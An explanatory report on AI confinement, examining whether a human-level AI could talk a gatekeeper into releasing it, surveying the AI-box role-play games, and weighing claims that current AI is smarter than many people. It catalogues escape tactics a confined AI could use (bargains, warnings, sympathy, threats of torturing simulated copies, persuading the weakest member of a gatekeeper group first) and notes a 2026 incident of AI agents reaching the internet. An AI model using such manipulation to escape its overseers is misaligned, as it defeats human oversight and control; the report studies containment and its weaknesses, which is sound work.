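# Could a human-level AI talk its way out of confinement, and are AI systems already smarter than many people?

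## The claim and the argument it belongs to

AI confinement means keeping an AI system on a computer whose only outside connection is a narrow channel, usually text, to a person. Writers on AI safety also call this boxing, and the computer the box. The person, called the gatekeeper, talks with the system and can release it, for instance by connecting the computer to the internet. The people who first discussed the idea had in mind machines much more capable than their builders and possibly hostile to them. Such a machine could do a great deal of damage with a factory or a network connection, but presumably much less if it could only exchange text with a gatekeeper.

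An old objection to confining an AI is that it might persuade its human gatekeeper to let it out. Even if it can only exchange text, it can still argue, promise, flatter, lie and threaten. The boldest version of the objection is that an AI no smarter than a person could do this. Separately, a growing number of people believe that today's AI systems are already smarter than many humans. Together, the two claims seem to imply that confinement with a human guard is already unsafe. But there is no well-known case of an AI talking its way out, so one of the claims might be wrong.

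### Why there is a gatekeeper at all

The obvious precaution, never talking to the system, would make it useless, because people build powerful AI to get cures, proofs and designs from it. Even a safety inspection requires somebody to look at the output and react to it. Much of the benefit would also come from giving the system more access to the world, so somebody eventually has to decide whether to grant it.

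*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers the simplest version of the set-up, an "Oracle", which is a confined AI that only answers questions. It points out that even if engineers make the box physically perfect, the AI still affects the world through its answers. Possible routes to release include feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly change the world in a way that later leads to release. That last route doesn't require a gatekeeper to knowingly agree. The claim discussed here covers only cases where a person who understands the choice, and may have started out determined to refuse, decides to let the AI out.

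In this report, persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. This includes blackmail and bribery, which people wouldn't usually call "convincing" someone, because either can get an AI released from confinement. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Persuasion is superhuman if it is clearly better than that of the best human persuaders in a stated setting. The setting matters because a brilliant car salesman may be bad at persuading a jury.

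### How the claim came to be about human-level AI

Early versions of the claim were about superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", and asked readers to imagine themselves locked at home with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do ten years of thinking in about five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs this fast "weakly superhuman".

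This is close to the human-level version, but it depends almost entirely on speed. It's less clear how much speed helps in a conversation than in a search for a flaw in the lock. Because the gatekeeper still reads at a human pace, the prisoner gets years to polish each message but can't send more of them.

In 2002 Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put the claim in its best-known form, a dialogue. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers. The other grants that this might work for a "dumber-than-human AI" but says that a "transhuman" one would simply convince its keepers to let it out. The dialogue leaves open whether a human-level AI, which falls between those two cases, could do the same.

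In the AI-box game, one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky, playing the AI, got out in three of five attempts "despite being of human intelligence himself", and concludes that a real AI should be much better at it. If a human player can do this by typing, then an AI that matches that player can do it too. There is a separate dispute about how much the games prove, but even taken at face value, they are evidence about a prepared and unusually motivated player, not about people in general.

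### The argument, forwards and backwards

Written out, the argument is short:

1. A human-level AI could talk its way out of confinement.
2. Present AI systems are already smarter than many people.
3. So present AI systems could talk their way out of confinement.

The argument also works in reverse. No AI system is known to have talked a gatekeeper into releasing it. If that is because no present system could, then (3) is false, and since (1) and (2) are supposed to imply (3), at least one of them is false too. Which one readers reject will depend on what they already believed. Those impressed by what AI systems can do will conclude that the stories about persuasive prisoners were exaggerated, while those impressed by the box games will conclude that the systems aren't as smart as their test results suggest.

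A related backwards argument uses a human prisoner rather than present AI. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* takes the success rate in the games to be about half, and finds it surprising that a few hours of talk could wear down a commitment when the gatekeeper can win by just saying no. The essay then imagines Yudkowsky locked up, perhaps for tax evasion. Its author suspects that the world would look different if a few hours of conversation could get a prisoner released. This counts directly against (1), but it is weaker than it looks, because a real prison has several guards, shifts, paperwork and penalties for a guard who opens the door, while the game has a single person with sole authority. Still, anyone who believes (1) needs to explain why the skill shows up so much more in the game than outside it.

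### Two meanings of "human-level"

Neither direction of the argument is valid as it stands, because the meaning of "human-level" changes between (1) and (2). A human-level AI is one that matches people in ability, but this definition leaves open which people and which tasks.

In (1), the people have to be skilled manipulators, and the task has to be getting a reluctant person to act. Most humans are human-level by definition, but if they were locked in a room with a text link to a guard, most probably couldn't persuade the guard to let them out. In (2), the comparison is usually with an average person, and the tasks usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems.

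*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 *Nature* commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, is a prominent recent case for something like (2). It argues that current systems have general intelligence. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises it, they weigh the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, which includes olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. On their view, the leading models already meet the lower two. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they add that we credit other people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence". That seems right, and it is a fair reason for the standard they choose. But a system could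 meet both of those tiers without ever having persuaded someone who didn't want to be persuaded.

One can repair the argument by holding the meaning fixed, and then it becomes clear what each repair costs:

| Meaning kept throughout | What (1) becomes | What (2) becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beats an average person on tests | Anything that tests above average could talk its way out | Supported by a good deal of evidence |
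| Matches a skilled human manipulator | Plausible, if one trusts the box games | A claim about persuasion, which general tests don't settle |

The top row makes (1) very hard to believe, since about half of all people score above average. The bottom row is the better argument. It depends on whether present systems are as persuasive as the most persuasive people, and experiments can at least partly test this.

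A defender of the original argument could instead add the premise that a system which outscores most people on tests will also match skilled persuaders. There are reasons to doubt this. Armstrong observes that evolution made humans very good at social tasks and less good at scientific and technical ones, and infers that an AI with our social skills would probably be far ahead of us technically. By the same reasoning, an AI could surpass most people on technical tests while still lagging behind them socially. Training may add to this gap, since *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive* notes that AI companies train their systems to be skilled software engineers but not to be more persuasive.

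However, AI systems may acquire persuasive skill anyway. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans on policy issues and charitable giving. These findings support the bottom row better than any exam result does. There is still a gap between persuading a member of the public with a mild view on a policy and persuading a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse.

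Some people reject the common scale. Armstrong doubts that "human level intelligence" is even a meaningful term for an AI, whose mind may be completely alien to ours. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test* describes a *Science* article that asks evaluators to stop measuring progress on a single scale towards human-level or superhuman intelligence, and to look at a system's strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. If that is right, (2) is incomplete rather than false, because it doesn't specify what AI systems are smarter at. The slide between terms also happens in the academic debate. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* commentary, objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the two were the same.

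### Why the missing escape proves little

The backwards version has a further problem, which would remain even if everybody agreed on what "human-level" meant. The premise it needs is that present systems *could not* talk their way out. The observation is only that none is known to have done so. For an AI to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, three things must hold:

- **Ability.** It can produce words that would move this gatekeeper.
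- **Inclination.** Something in its goals or training leads it to try.
- **Opportunity.** It is actually in a box, with a gatekeeper who can open it.

Writers on the subject often assume that the AI is inclined to escape. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* gives its Oracle the goal of escaping, with the maximum possible reward for getting out, in order to design safeguards that hold under pessimistic conditions. That assumption is sensible in a design exercise, but it isn't evidence of how often real systems try to escape. By contrast, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats persuading or tricking gatekeepers as one way for a superintelligence to escape containment, and models the safety of the system's goals separately.

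A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that $N$ confined systems each have one conversation with a gatekeeper, that each tries to get out with probability $q$, and that an attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no release at all is

$$(1-pq)^N.$$

Suppose $N = 20$ and the systems are very good persuaders, with $p = 0.5$. If every system tries, the chance of no release is about one in a million, so seeing no releases would be excellent evidence that the systems are not that good. If only one system in a hundred tries, the chance of no release is about 90%, so seeing none is almost no evidence about $p$. If nobody has run the set-up, $N$ is zero and the formula gives 1 for any level of ability.

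For present systems, $N$ is probably small. Companies sell access to their best models and connect many of them to the internet as part of the product, so these models aren't confined in the first place. Ordinary users also have no power to release a model they chat with.

A commenter on *my brush with superhuman persuasion* recalls a case from January 2023 in which a chatbot persuaded a user during a role-play that resembled the box. This is an anecdote about a pretend release, but it is a reason to say "no known case" rather than "it has never happened". A different kind of breakout, a real one, occurred in the OpenAI agent cyberattacks of 2026, when several AI agents gained access to the internet. That makes it harder to assume that a system will stay where its developers put it, but it is poor evidence about whether a gatekeeper would have agreed to release it.

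### The systems in question, as of December 2026

In December 2026, the strongest public AI systems come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AI systems have proved theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades, which is at least close to the top tier in the *Nature* commentary. It is therefore easy to defend the claim that AI systems are "smarter than many people" at tasks of this kind, but proving theorems doesn't measure their ability to persuade.

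Disagreements about the argument are mostly about how to fill these gaps. People dispute what the box games show, given that the players keep the conversations secret, and whether people and AI systems fit on one scale of intelligence, and what a high benchmark score measures if they do. Few now deny that AI systems can shift opinions in experiments, but it is much less clear that the same methods would work on someone whose whole job is to refuse. A separate dispute, which doesn't depend on confinement, is about how much harm a superhuman persuader could do through ordinary conversations with the public.

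## Could a confined AI persuade its gatekeeper to release it?

In the 2002 dialogue that made the claim famous, the sceptic says, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." Yudkowsky answers that the AI would make its gatekeeper want to say yes. He argues that a mind that thinks both faster and better than a human could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

The sceptic is right that words on a screen can't force anybody to type "yes", and Yudkowsky doesn't claim they can. He argues that being able to refuse gives little protection once the gatekeeper no longer wants to. Similarly, people who have quit smoking can always refuse a cigarette, but some start again because they want one.

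The sceptic also can't imagine anything that even a transhuman AI could say to change this. Yudkowsky, in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, replies that people who can't think of an argument that would convince them just haven't found one yet. That's fair, but it only removes an objection to the claim and doesn't show that such an argument exists. Somebody has to produce one to show that, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself.

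The dispute was about a transhuman AI, but Yudkowsky could only test the claim with a human playing the AI. The claim that a human-level AI could persuade its gatekeeper rests almost entirely on wins by people in that role. How strong this evidence is depends on who played, under what rules, and how often they lost.

### The rules of the game

The two players talk by text for at least two hours. The first two games had almost no other rules except secrecy. After the second, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol, and later players mostly used it or a variant. In the standard version, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum if the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI.

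The AI player may lie, threaten and flatter without limit within the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or threaten real harm. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words of release doesn't count. Neither does winning a concession that a real AI could obviously use to escape, such as a limited internet connection. The players may reveal only the outcome unless both consent to share more.

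The gatekeeper has to keep talking until time runs out, but can resist in any way, including by being illogical, refusing flatly or dropping out of character. The gatekeeper also makes the final decision on what the rules mean. But the AI player decides the results of any test in the imaginary world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and the gatekeeper can't reply that it killed the patients. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can type "one week later" and continue the conversation. The gatekeeper also has to decide alone, without consulting anyone.

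In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) described the people he was arguing with. They planned to build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them that it was friendly, and they said they couldn't imagine it convincing them against their will. Yudkowsky didn't intend the AI-box game to be a fair contest. He meant it to show that this could happen, and one clean win would be enough.

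### Who won, and who says so

Nobody keeps an official record of AI box games, and most accounts are players' own posts, some of which other people checked. Yudkowsky reported his two games of 2002, played for $10 and $20, and later disclosed three more against people who had offered him thousands of dollars. The forum user Tuxedage described playing both roles in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage's follow-up, *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, covers two games played for $300 each, or $750 if the AI player won.

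Justin Corwin ran the longest series, 26 games in which he approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. It is also the least documented, with only a single line in LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*. Three more reports are pinkgothic's *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, and Double's *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*. Pinkgothic published most of the log with the gatekeeper's consent.

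| AI player | Gatekeeper | Winner | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | AI player | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | AI player | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky, three later games | Unnamed, for high stakes | AI player once, then gatekeeper twice | Yudkowsky |
| Justin Corwin, 26 games | People he approached | AI player in "many", but not all | LessWrong |
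| Tuxedage, first game | Unnamed | Gatekeeper | Tuxedage |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Gatekeeper | Tuxedage |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | AI player | Tuxedage; a reader of the log confirmed that it followed the rules |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | Gatekeeper | Tuxedage and Alexei |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Gatekeeper | Tuxedage and the gatekeeper; Alexei read the log |
| pinkgothic | An acquaintance | AI player | pinkgothic |
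| Ra | Datawitch | AI player | Datawitch |
| Double | DaemonicSigil | Gatekeeper | Double, with a witness |

The AI player won six of thirteen games, excluding Corwin's, for which there is no count. Tuxedage also reports a personal record of three wins and three losses, which must include at least one win that isn't in the table.

Six out of thirteen is close to the "about half" that people often quote, but it isn't a reliable success rate. Tuxedage, who knew the scene well, wrote in 2013 that a win for the AI player was "the exception rather than the norm" among the many games played. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested a likely reason for the discrepancy. Gatekeepers who win as expected may not bother to tell anyone, since refusing for two hours gives them little to write about. The commenter was one such gatekeeper, and another commenter recalled easily winning against a friend in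 2015.

The players' own predictions weren't a much better guide. Before their games, Alexei put the chance of losing at 2%, the anonymous gatekeeper at under 1%, and pinkgothic's gatekeeper at 0%. Of the three, only pinkgothic's gatekeeper lost. Tuxedage put the chance of beating Alexei at 90% and the anonymous gatekeeper at 85%, but lost both games.

Both winning gatekeepers were still impressed. Alexei thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% of the time, and the anonymous gatekeeper said 90%. Tuxedage wondered whether they were just rationalising having paid to play, which seems like a real possibility. Tuxedage's two losses are better evidence than the gatekeepers' opinions.

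The kind of people who won also matters for the human-level claim. Tuxedage prepared scripts, reasoning that the AI player has no time to think during the game, and one reader suggested that this preparation substitutes for a real AI's faster thinking. But not all the winners were specialists. pinkgothic expected to lose and denied being a persuasive arguer. Datawitch described Ra as smart and charismatic, though not excessively so, but Ra had the big advantage of living with the gatekeeper and knowing them well. These cases suggest that winning doesn't require an extraordinarily skilled manipulator, at least against some gatekeepers.

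### Arguments that don't need anyone to win

The philosopher David Chalmers focused on what a confined AI could learn about the outside world. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog account of a talk he gave, lists his conditions for containing a superintelligence. Its makers should create it in a simulated world, give it no external input and no "red pill" (anything that would reveal the simulation), and go slowly. People may watch, but the minds inside must not be able to tell how the watchers react, because they could use that information to manipulate people into letting them out. Chalmers's 2010 paper *The Singularity* starts from I. J. Good's argument that a machine far better than any human at intellectual work could design even better machines. The makers may therefore soon have to contain something far more intelligent than they are.

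By this standard, a box with a gatekeeper leaks all the time. The AI learns something about the gatekeeper from every question the gatekeeper types, and it learns from every reaction whether its last message worked. Persuaders need this feedback. Chalmers's reasoning explains where persuasive power could come from and suggests a partial remedy, which is to limit the gatekeeper to questions fixed in advance. It doesn't show how much a given amount of feedback helps. A human-level AI would get roughly the feedback that a human prisoner gets from talking to a guard, and most prisoners don't persuade their guards to release them.

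Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among six abilities that would give a machine strategic power, and includes persuading gatekeepers among its uses. He also argues that a machine needn't start with this ability, because one that is good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the rest later. This is a decent reason not to assume that a technically brilliant AI with poor social skills would be harmless, but it applies only if the AI can improve itself while still confined.

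Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments are both about machines that surpass humans, and neither applies to human-level AI without further support. If you doubt that superintelligence is possible, or only want to know about an AI that matches a clever person, they give you little reason to expect an escape. The games are the only part of the case that directly concerns human-level AI.

### What the AI could say

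The players keep most transcripts secret, so people have spent a lot of time guessing what the winning messages were. Yudkowsky has said only that there was no clever trick and that he did it "the hard way". But it's easy to describe in general terms what a confined AI could use to persuade its gatekeeper.

The AI could offer a bargain, such as a cure for the gatekeeper's illness in return for release. A commenter on Tuxedage's post thought this ought to end in an impasse, since neither side has any reason to keep its word. The gatekeeper could take the cure and keep the AI confined, or the AI could leave without providing the cure. The AI could solve half of this problem by providing the cure first, but it would then have to hope that the gatekeeper felt obliged to release it.

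The AI can also promise benefits to everyone else without offering the gatekeeper a deal, by pointing out that people die every day of things it could fix. A rule change in Alexei's game would have weakened this appeal. Alexei feared that the AI player could win too easily by inventing a convenient backstory, such as an AI built with extraordinary care for safety, so the two players agreed that the gatekeeper would decide the facts of the imaginary world. If the AI player brought up the 150,000 people who die each day, Alexei could reply that nobody dies in that world, an option a real gatekeeper wouldn't have.

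Warnings work in a similar way. The AI might say that a less careful group is about to release a worse AI, and that only it can stop that one. Moral claims concern the AI itself, which can argue that somebody has locked it up though it has done nothing wrong. Sympathy may be more persuasive than any of these. Tuxedage suspected that good novelists would be strong AI players, since they can make readers care about people who don't exist, and advised gatekeepers to resist empathy "at all costs". The AI can also make threats. In the strangest, which appears on LessWrong's page, it says that it will torture vast numbers of simulated copies of the gatekeeper, each in exactly the gatekeeper's present situation, so the gatekeeper should expect to be one of the copies.

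Another commenter on Tuxedage's post offered a theory of why such appeals might work on people who pride themselves on careful reasoning. The value of releasing the AI, like the value of keeping it confined, is a sum over a huge number of possible consequences, good and bad. The AI mentions only the good consequences of release and the bad consequences of confinement. A gatekeeper who weighs each of these by its probability and adds them up will favour release, even if every step is correct, because the AI chose which consequences to include.

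If this is right, someone who doesn't do the sum is safer than someone who does it well. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion from Tolkien's hobbits. The Ring offers Sam an army and a garden the size of a country, but he only wants a small garden, which he can have without it. An AI likewise has little to offer a gatekeeper who doesn't want much.

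### Objections to the games

The secrecy rule annoys a lot of people. Yudkowsky adopted it because he expected readers of a transcript to say that they wouldn't have fallen for that. In a second message of July 2002, also headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, he wrote that people who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. pinkgothic's published log was a small test of this. One of the first readers to comment said that, if worried about the AI's intentions, they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, but they still found the log very convincing as evidence that someone would let such an AI out. So Yudkowsky predicted the reaction correctly, but may have overestimated how much it would harm his case.

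Secrecy prevents outsiders from distinguishing a real release from a pretended one. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that the AI player may only have persuaded the gatekeeper to *say* they opened the box, either with a bribe or by appealing to a shared wish that people take AI risk seriously. The commenter proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few narrow questions, such as whether there was a bribe. Tuxedage's games had a roughly similar check.

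Datawitch defended the rule on different grounds, saying that the conversation contained things Datawitch wouldn't want online and that it would have gone differently if both players had expected an audience. Another commenter added that a gatekeeper who expects publication has a strong extra motive to refuse, to avoid becoming known as the sucker who let the AI out.

I don't think outright fraud explains the record, because several AI players published defeats that they clearly found painful, and people who invent results don't usually invent painful defeats.

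The wish to help a cause is harder to rule out, because many of the gatekeepers shared the AI players' worries. More public logs would help. Besides pinkgothic's log, the AI Alignment Forum lists one from a game between the users MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

Self-selection is a related worry. The *Lord of the Rings* essay argues that people who think about strange AI scenarios, and who are unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument, are the wrong people to guard an AI. It suggests instead choosing someone with a simple and firm morality, or someone with special training, such as a prison guard or a spy. Yudkowsky's selection went partly the other way, since his stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them, although he relaxed this for the high-stakes games.

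The players are a bad sample of the public, but the people guarding a real confined AI might be quite like them. AI companies already have staff who read a model's output and decide whether to approve its release, and one of Datawitch's commenters thinks these staff overrate their own resistance.

Datawitch knew that releasing Ra wouldn't unleash anything on the world, and several commenters thought this made the result worthless. Yudkowsky won both of his low-stakes games and only one of his three high-stakes games, which fits the idea that stakes matter, but five games are too few to show much. If his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, he would have won both low-stakes games 30% of the time. One of Datawitch's commenters offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could talk them into a release, and predicted that nobody would take the bet.

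Datawitch answered that the game is also easier for the gatekeeper than the real job would be, because a player has to hold out for two hours against a human rather than eight hours a day against something smarter. One could add that the AI player has nothing real to offer, while an AI with an actual cure for cancer would have far more to bargain with. But a real gatekeeper would also have far more to fear from opening the box, and it isn't obvious which of these matters more.

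No message can persuade a gatekeeper who really does type "no" regardless of what the message says. Tuxedage found this tactic so irritating that his version of the rules banned one-letter replies and browsing other websites during the game. But people who meant to follow a policy of fixed refusal have abandoned it, and even the anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage came close to doing so. That gatekeeper planned to steer the conversation towards things they wouldn't take seriously, which worked until Tuxedage made the discussion personal.

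The policy also defeats the purpose of having a gatekeeper, who has to be willing to release the AI if the evidence of its safety is good. However, a persuasive AI can make bad evidence look good. An organisation that never intends to release its AI doesn't need to give anyone the power to do it. One participant in a forum discussion compared this to prisons, where psychologists often talk to prisoners but aren't given keys to the cells.

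Finally, a real gatekeeper can stop the conversation, wait a day before deciding and ask a colleague. When a reader later asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the decision to release the AI, SoundLogic said no, after "a fair bit of thought", and described the game as having induced a temporary phase of wanting to let the AI out. A temporary phase would be enough for an AI that could escape in a minute, but if the rules had required SoundLogic to confirm the decision a week later, the gatekeeper would apparently have won. Alexei also had to leave as soon as the time was up, and Tuxedage suspected that a longer conversation would have ended in a release. The game's rules remove what is probably the easiest defence available, so its results are weak evidence about gatekeepers who have it.

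### A hundred conversations and a second gatekeeper

A real gatekeeper would probably talk to the AI more than once. Suppose that each conversation has a probability $p$ of ending in release, and that the conversations are independent. The chance of at least one release in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 2%, one conversation is fairly safe, but a hundred give about an 87% chance of at least one release. The 2% is only illustrative, but it isn't especially pessimistic. DaemonicSigil guessed that Double's strategy, which had just failed, would work on 15% of LessWrong readers. Double concluded that even a mediocre strategy eventually wins if you keep playing. At 15% a game, seven games against different readers would give about a 68% chance of at least one win.

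In theory, requiring two gatekeepers to agree makes release much less likely. If each has a 2% chance of agreeing to release the AI in one conversation, and they err independently, the chance that both agree is 0.04%. Over a hundred conversations, the chance of release is about 4%. In the forum discussion *The AI Box Experiment*, Byzantine Laser guessed that AI players would do much worse against a group, especially one of three or more.

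Both figures assume independence, and correlation pushes them in opposite directions. For the 87%, suppose the 2% is an average, with one gatekeeper in ten having a 20% chance of giving in during any conversation and the other nine never giving in. If the AI talks to a hundred different gatekeepers, the chance of a release is still 87%. If it talks to the same gatekeeper a hundred times, the chance is only about 10%, because that gatekeeper is probably one who never gives in. Rotating gatekeepers would therefore be a bad idea in this example, since the AI would almost certainly meet some who might release it. But a single gatekeeper may wear down over time, and an AI that remembers its earlier attempts can learn what works on that person.

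With two gatekeepers, correlation makes things worse. What matters is how likely the second is to agree once the first has:

| Chance that the second gatekeeper agrees, given that the first has | Chance of release over 100 independent conversations |
| --- | --- |
| 2% (independent) | 4% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 87% |

The number is probably well above 2%. Two gatekeepers from the same organisation probably have similar training and values, so a message that persuades one is more likely than average to persuade the other. They also talk to each other. The comment thread *I think for a superintelligence it would be a piece of cake* includes an argument that a group might be easier to persuade than one person. The AI could start with the weakest member and then use that person to persuade the rest, some of whom might resist a computer but not a colleague. If the organisation had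 already picked its best candidate as the sole gatekeeper, adding more people would also lower the average quality.

Most of this assumes that every gatekeeper talks to the AI. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of the connection to people who have little or no contact with the AI. Similarly, a prisoner who wins over the guard on the cell block still has to get past another guard at the front door. The second person would hear the AI's case only secondhand, which should lower the conditional probability, though nobody knows by how much. In 2002 Yudkowsky listed several versions of the game with a committee of gatekeepers, including one in which the AI can talk secretly to each member, but said he didn't have time to run them. All the games in the table had one gatekeeper.

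### What thirteen games can't measure

Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but an anecdote is enough to refute the claim he was targeting. Some people who said that nobody could talk them into opening the box then opened it for an ordinary human typing messages to them. Unless all of these gatekeepers were pretending, release by talk alone is possible without superintelligence.

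The existing games don't establish a success rate, which an organisation needs when deciding whether to rely on a gatekeeper. If it wants the total risk over a hundred independent conversations to stay below 5%, the chance of release in each conversation, $p$, has to be below about 0.05%, or one in two thousand. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 games without a single release. The existing games are too few by a factor of several hundred, and an unknown number of defeats are missing from the record.

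More games of the same kind are unlikely to fill the gap in the evidence. Yudkowsky stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Tuxedage, disgusted by some of his own tactics, raised his price to $3,000 a game plus another $3,000 for a win, and hoped nobody would pay it. Using an actual AI system would solve the shortage of people willing to play the AI, but the experimenters would still need thousands of gatekeepers with a real reason to refuse to release it.

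## The view that AI systems are already smarter than many people

In the box games, a person playing the AI sometimes got the gatekeeper to open the box. Whether today's AI systems match people is a separate question, and the claim that they are already smarter than many people could mean two things.

The view can mean that AI systems are better than most people at many tasks or, more strongly, that they are smarter than many people overall, in the way that one colleague can be smarter than another. A list of such tasks is enough to support the weaker claim but not the stronger one. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than everyone at long division but isn't smarter than anyone. The stronger claim also requires weighing what a system does badly against what it does well, and two people who agree about every task on the list can still disagree about how to do that.

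### The argument from behaviour

The idea that AI is already generally intelligent is older than the current systems. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared the models of its day to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose. The fullest recent version is the February 2026 *Nature* commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. It is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text.

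Chen and colleagues use a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. As Johnson explains, they look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each domain. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they point out that when we judge whether other people have this kind of intelligence, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" rather than by looking inside their heads. They argue that the same kind of evidence should be enough for machines.

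Individual people must also be able to meet the standard, and nobody is good at everything. So the commentary doesn't require a system to be free of errors, master every field, work like a brain or surpass humans. Chen's summary, which Johnson quotes, is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

The paper's three tiers of evidence are Turing-test level, expert and superhuman. The paper doesn't require the superhuman tier, which is for revolutionary breakthroughs, because hardly any human meets it.

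If the argument works, it shows that language models have general intelligence, as nearly all people do, but not that they have more of it than many people. The evidence for the models is stronger than what we ask of other people, but strong evidence that something is present isn't evidence that there is a lot of it.

The expert tier comes closer to supporting the strong claim because it includes olympiad gold medals, and most people would score close to zero at an olympiad. But a gold medal shows high performance on olympiad problems, so it is another item on the weak claim's list.

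### Five minutes of conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the commentary.) Each interrogator talked to the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one they thought was human.

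The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some of the models got a persona to play. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so 50% would mean interrogators couldn't tell the difference.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
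| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check on whether the interrogators were guessing at random. If they had been, ELIZA would have won half its games too. It won 23%, and many of the people who chose it as the human did so because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

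The Turing test result is odd evidence of intelligence, because GPT-4.5 won by playing a 19-year-old who likes video games, writes replies of under five words and doesn't know much about the world. It did twice as well when it hid most of what it knew. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and quizzed the witnesses on knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Their verdicts were among the most likely to be correct when the reason they gave was that the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

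So the 73% result adds only a modest ability to the weak claim's list, that of passing for a person in a short chat with a stranger. The result is also relevant to confinement. Jones and Bergen describe the test as an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive, since the model has to give people a false belief about what it is. But the interrogators lost nothing by being fooled, whereas a gatekeeper has a good reason to be suspicious.

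### Proofs and diagnoses

The evidence for the expert tier has become much stronger since GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When the model came out, Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president said artificial general intelligence is here.

Some AI systems now belong in the superhuman tier too. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. According to Scott Aaronson's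 *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

These results settle one part of the debate. Early in 2026, two commenters on the post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* at the philosophy blog Leiter Reports made points that were reasonable then but don't describe well what happened that autumn. One argued that language models can only fill in gaps between things they have already seen, and that there was no evidence they could produce original proofs. The other quoted a paper that called AI's successes on a collection of smaller problems low-hanging fruit.

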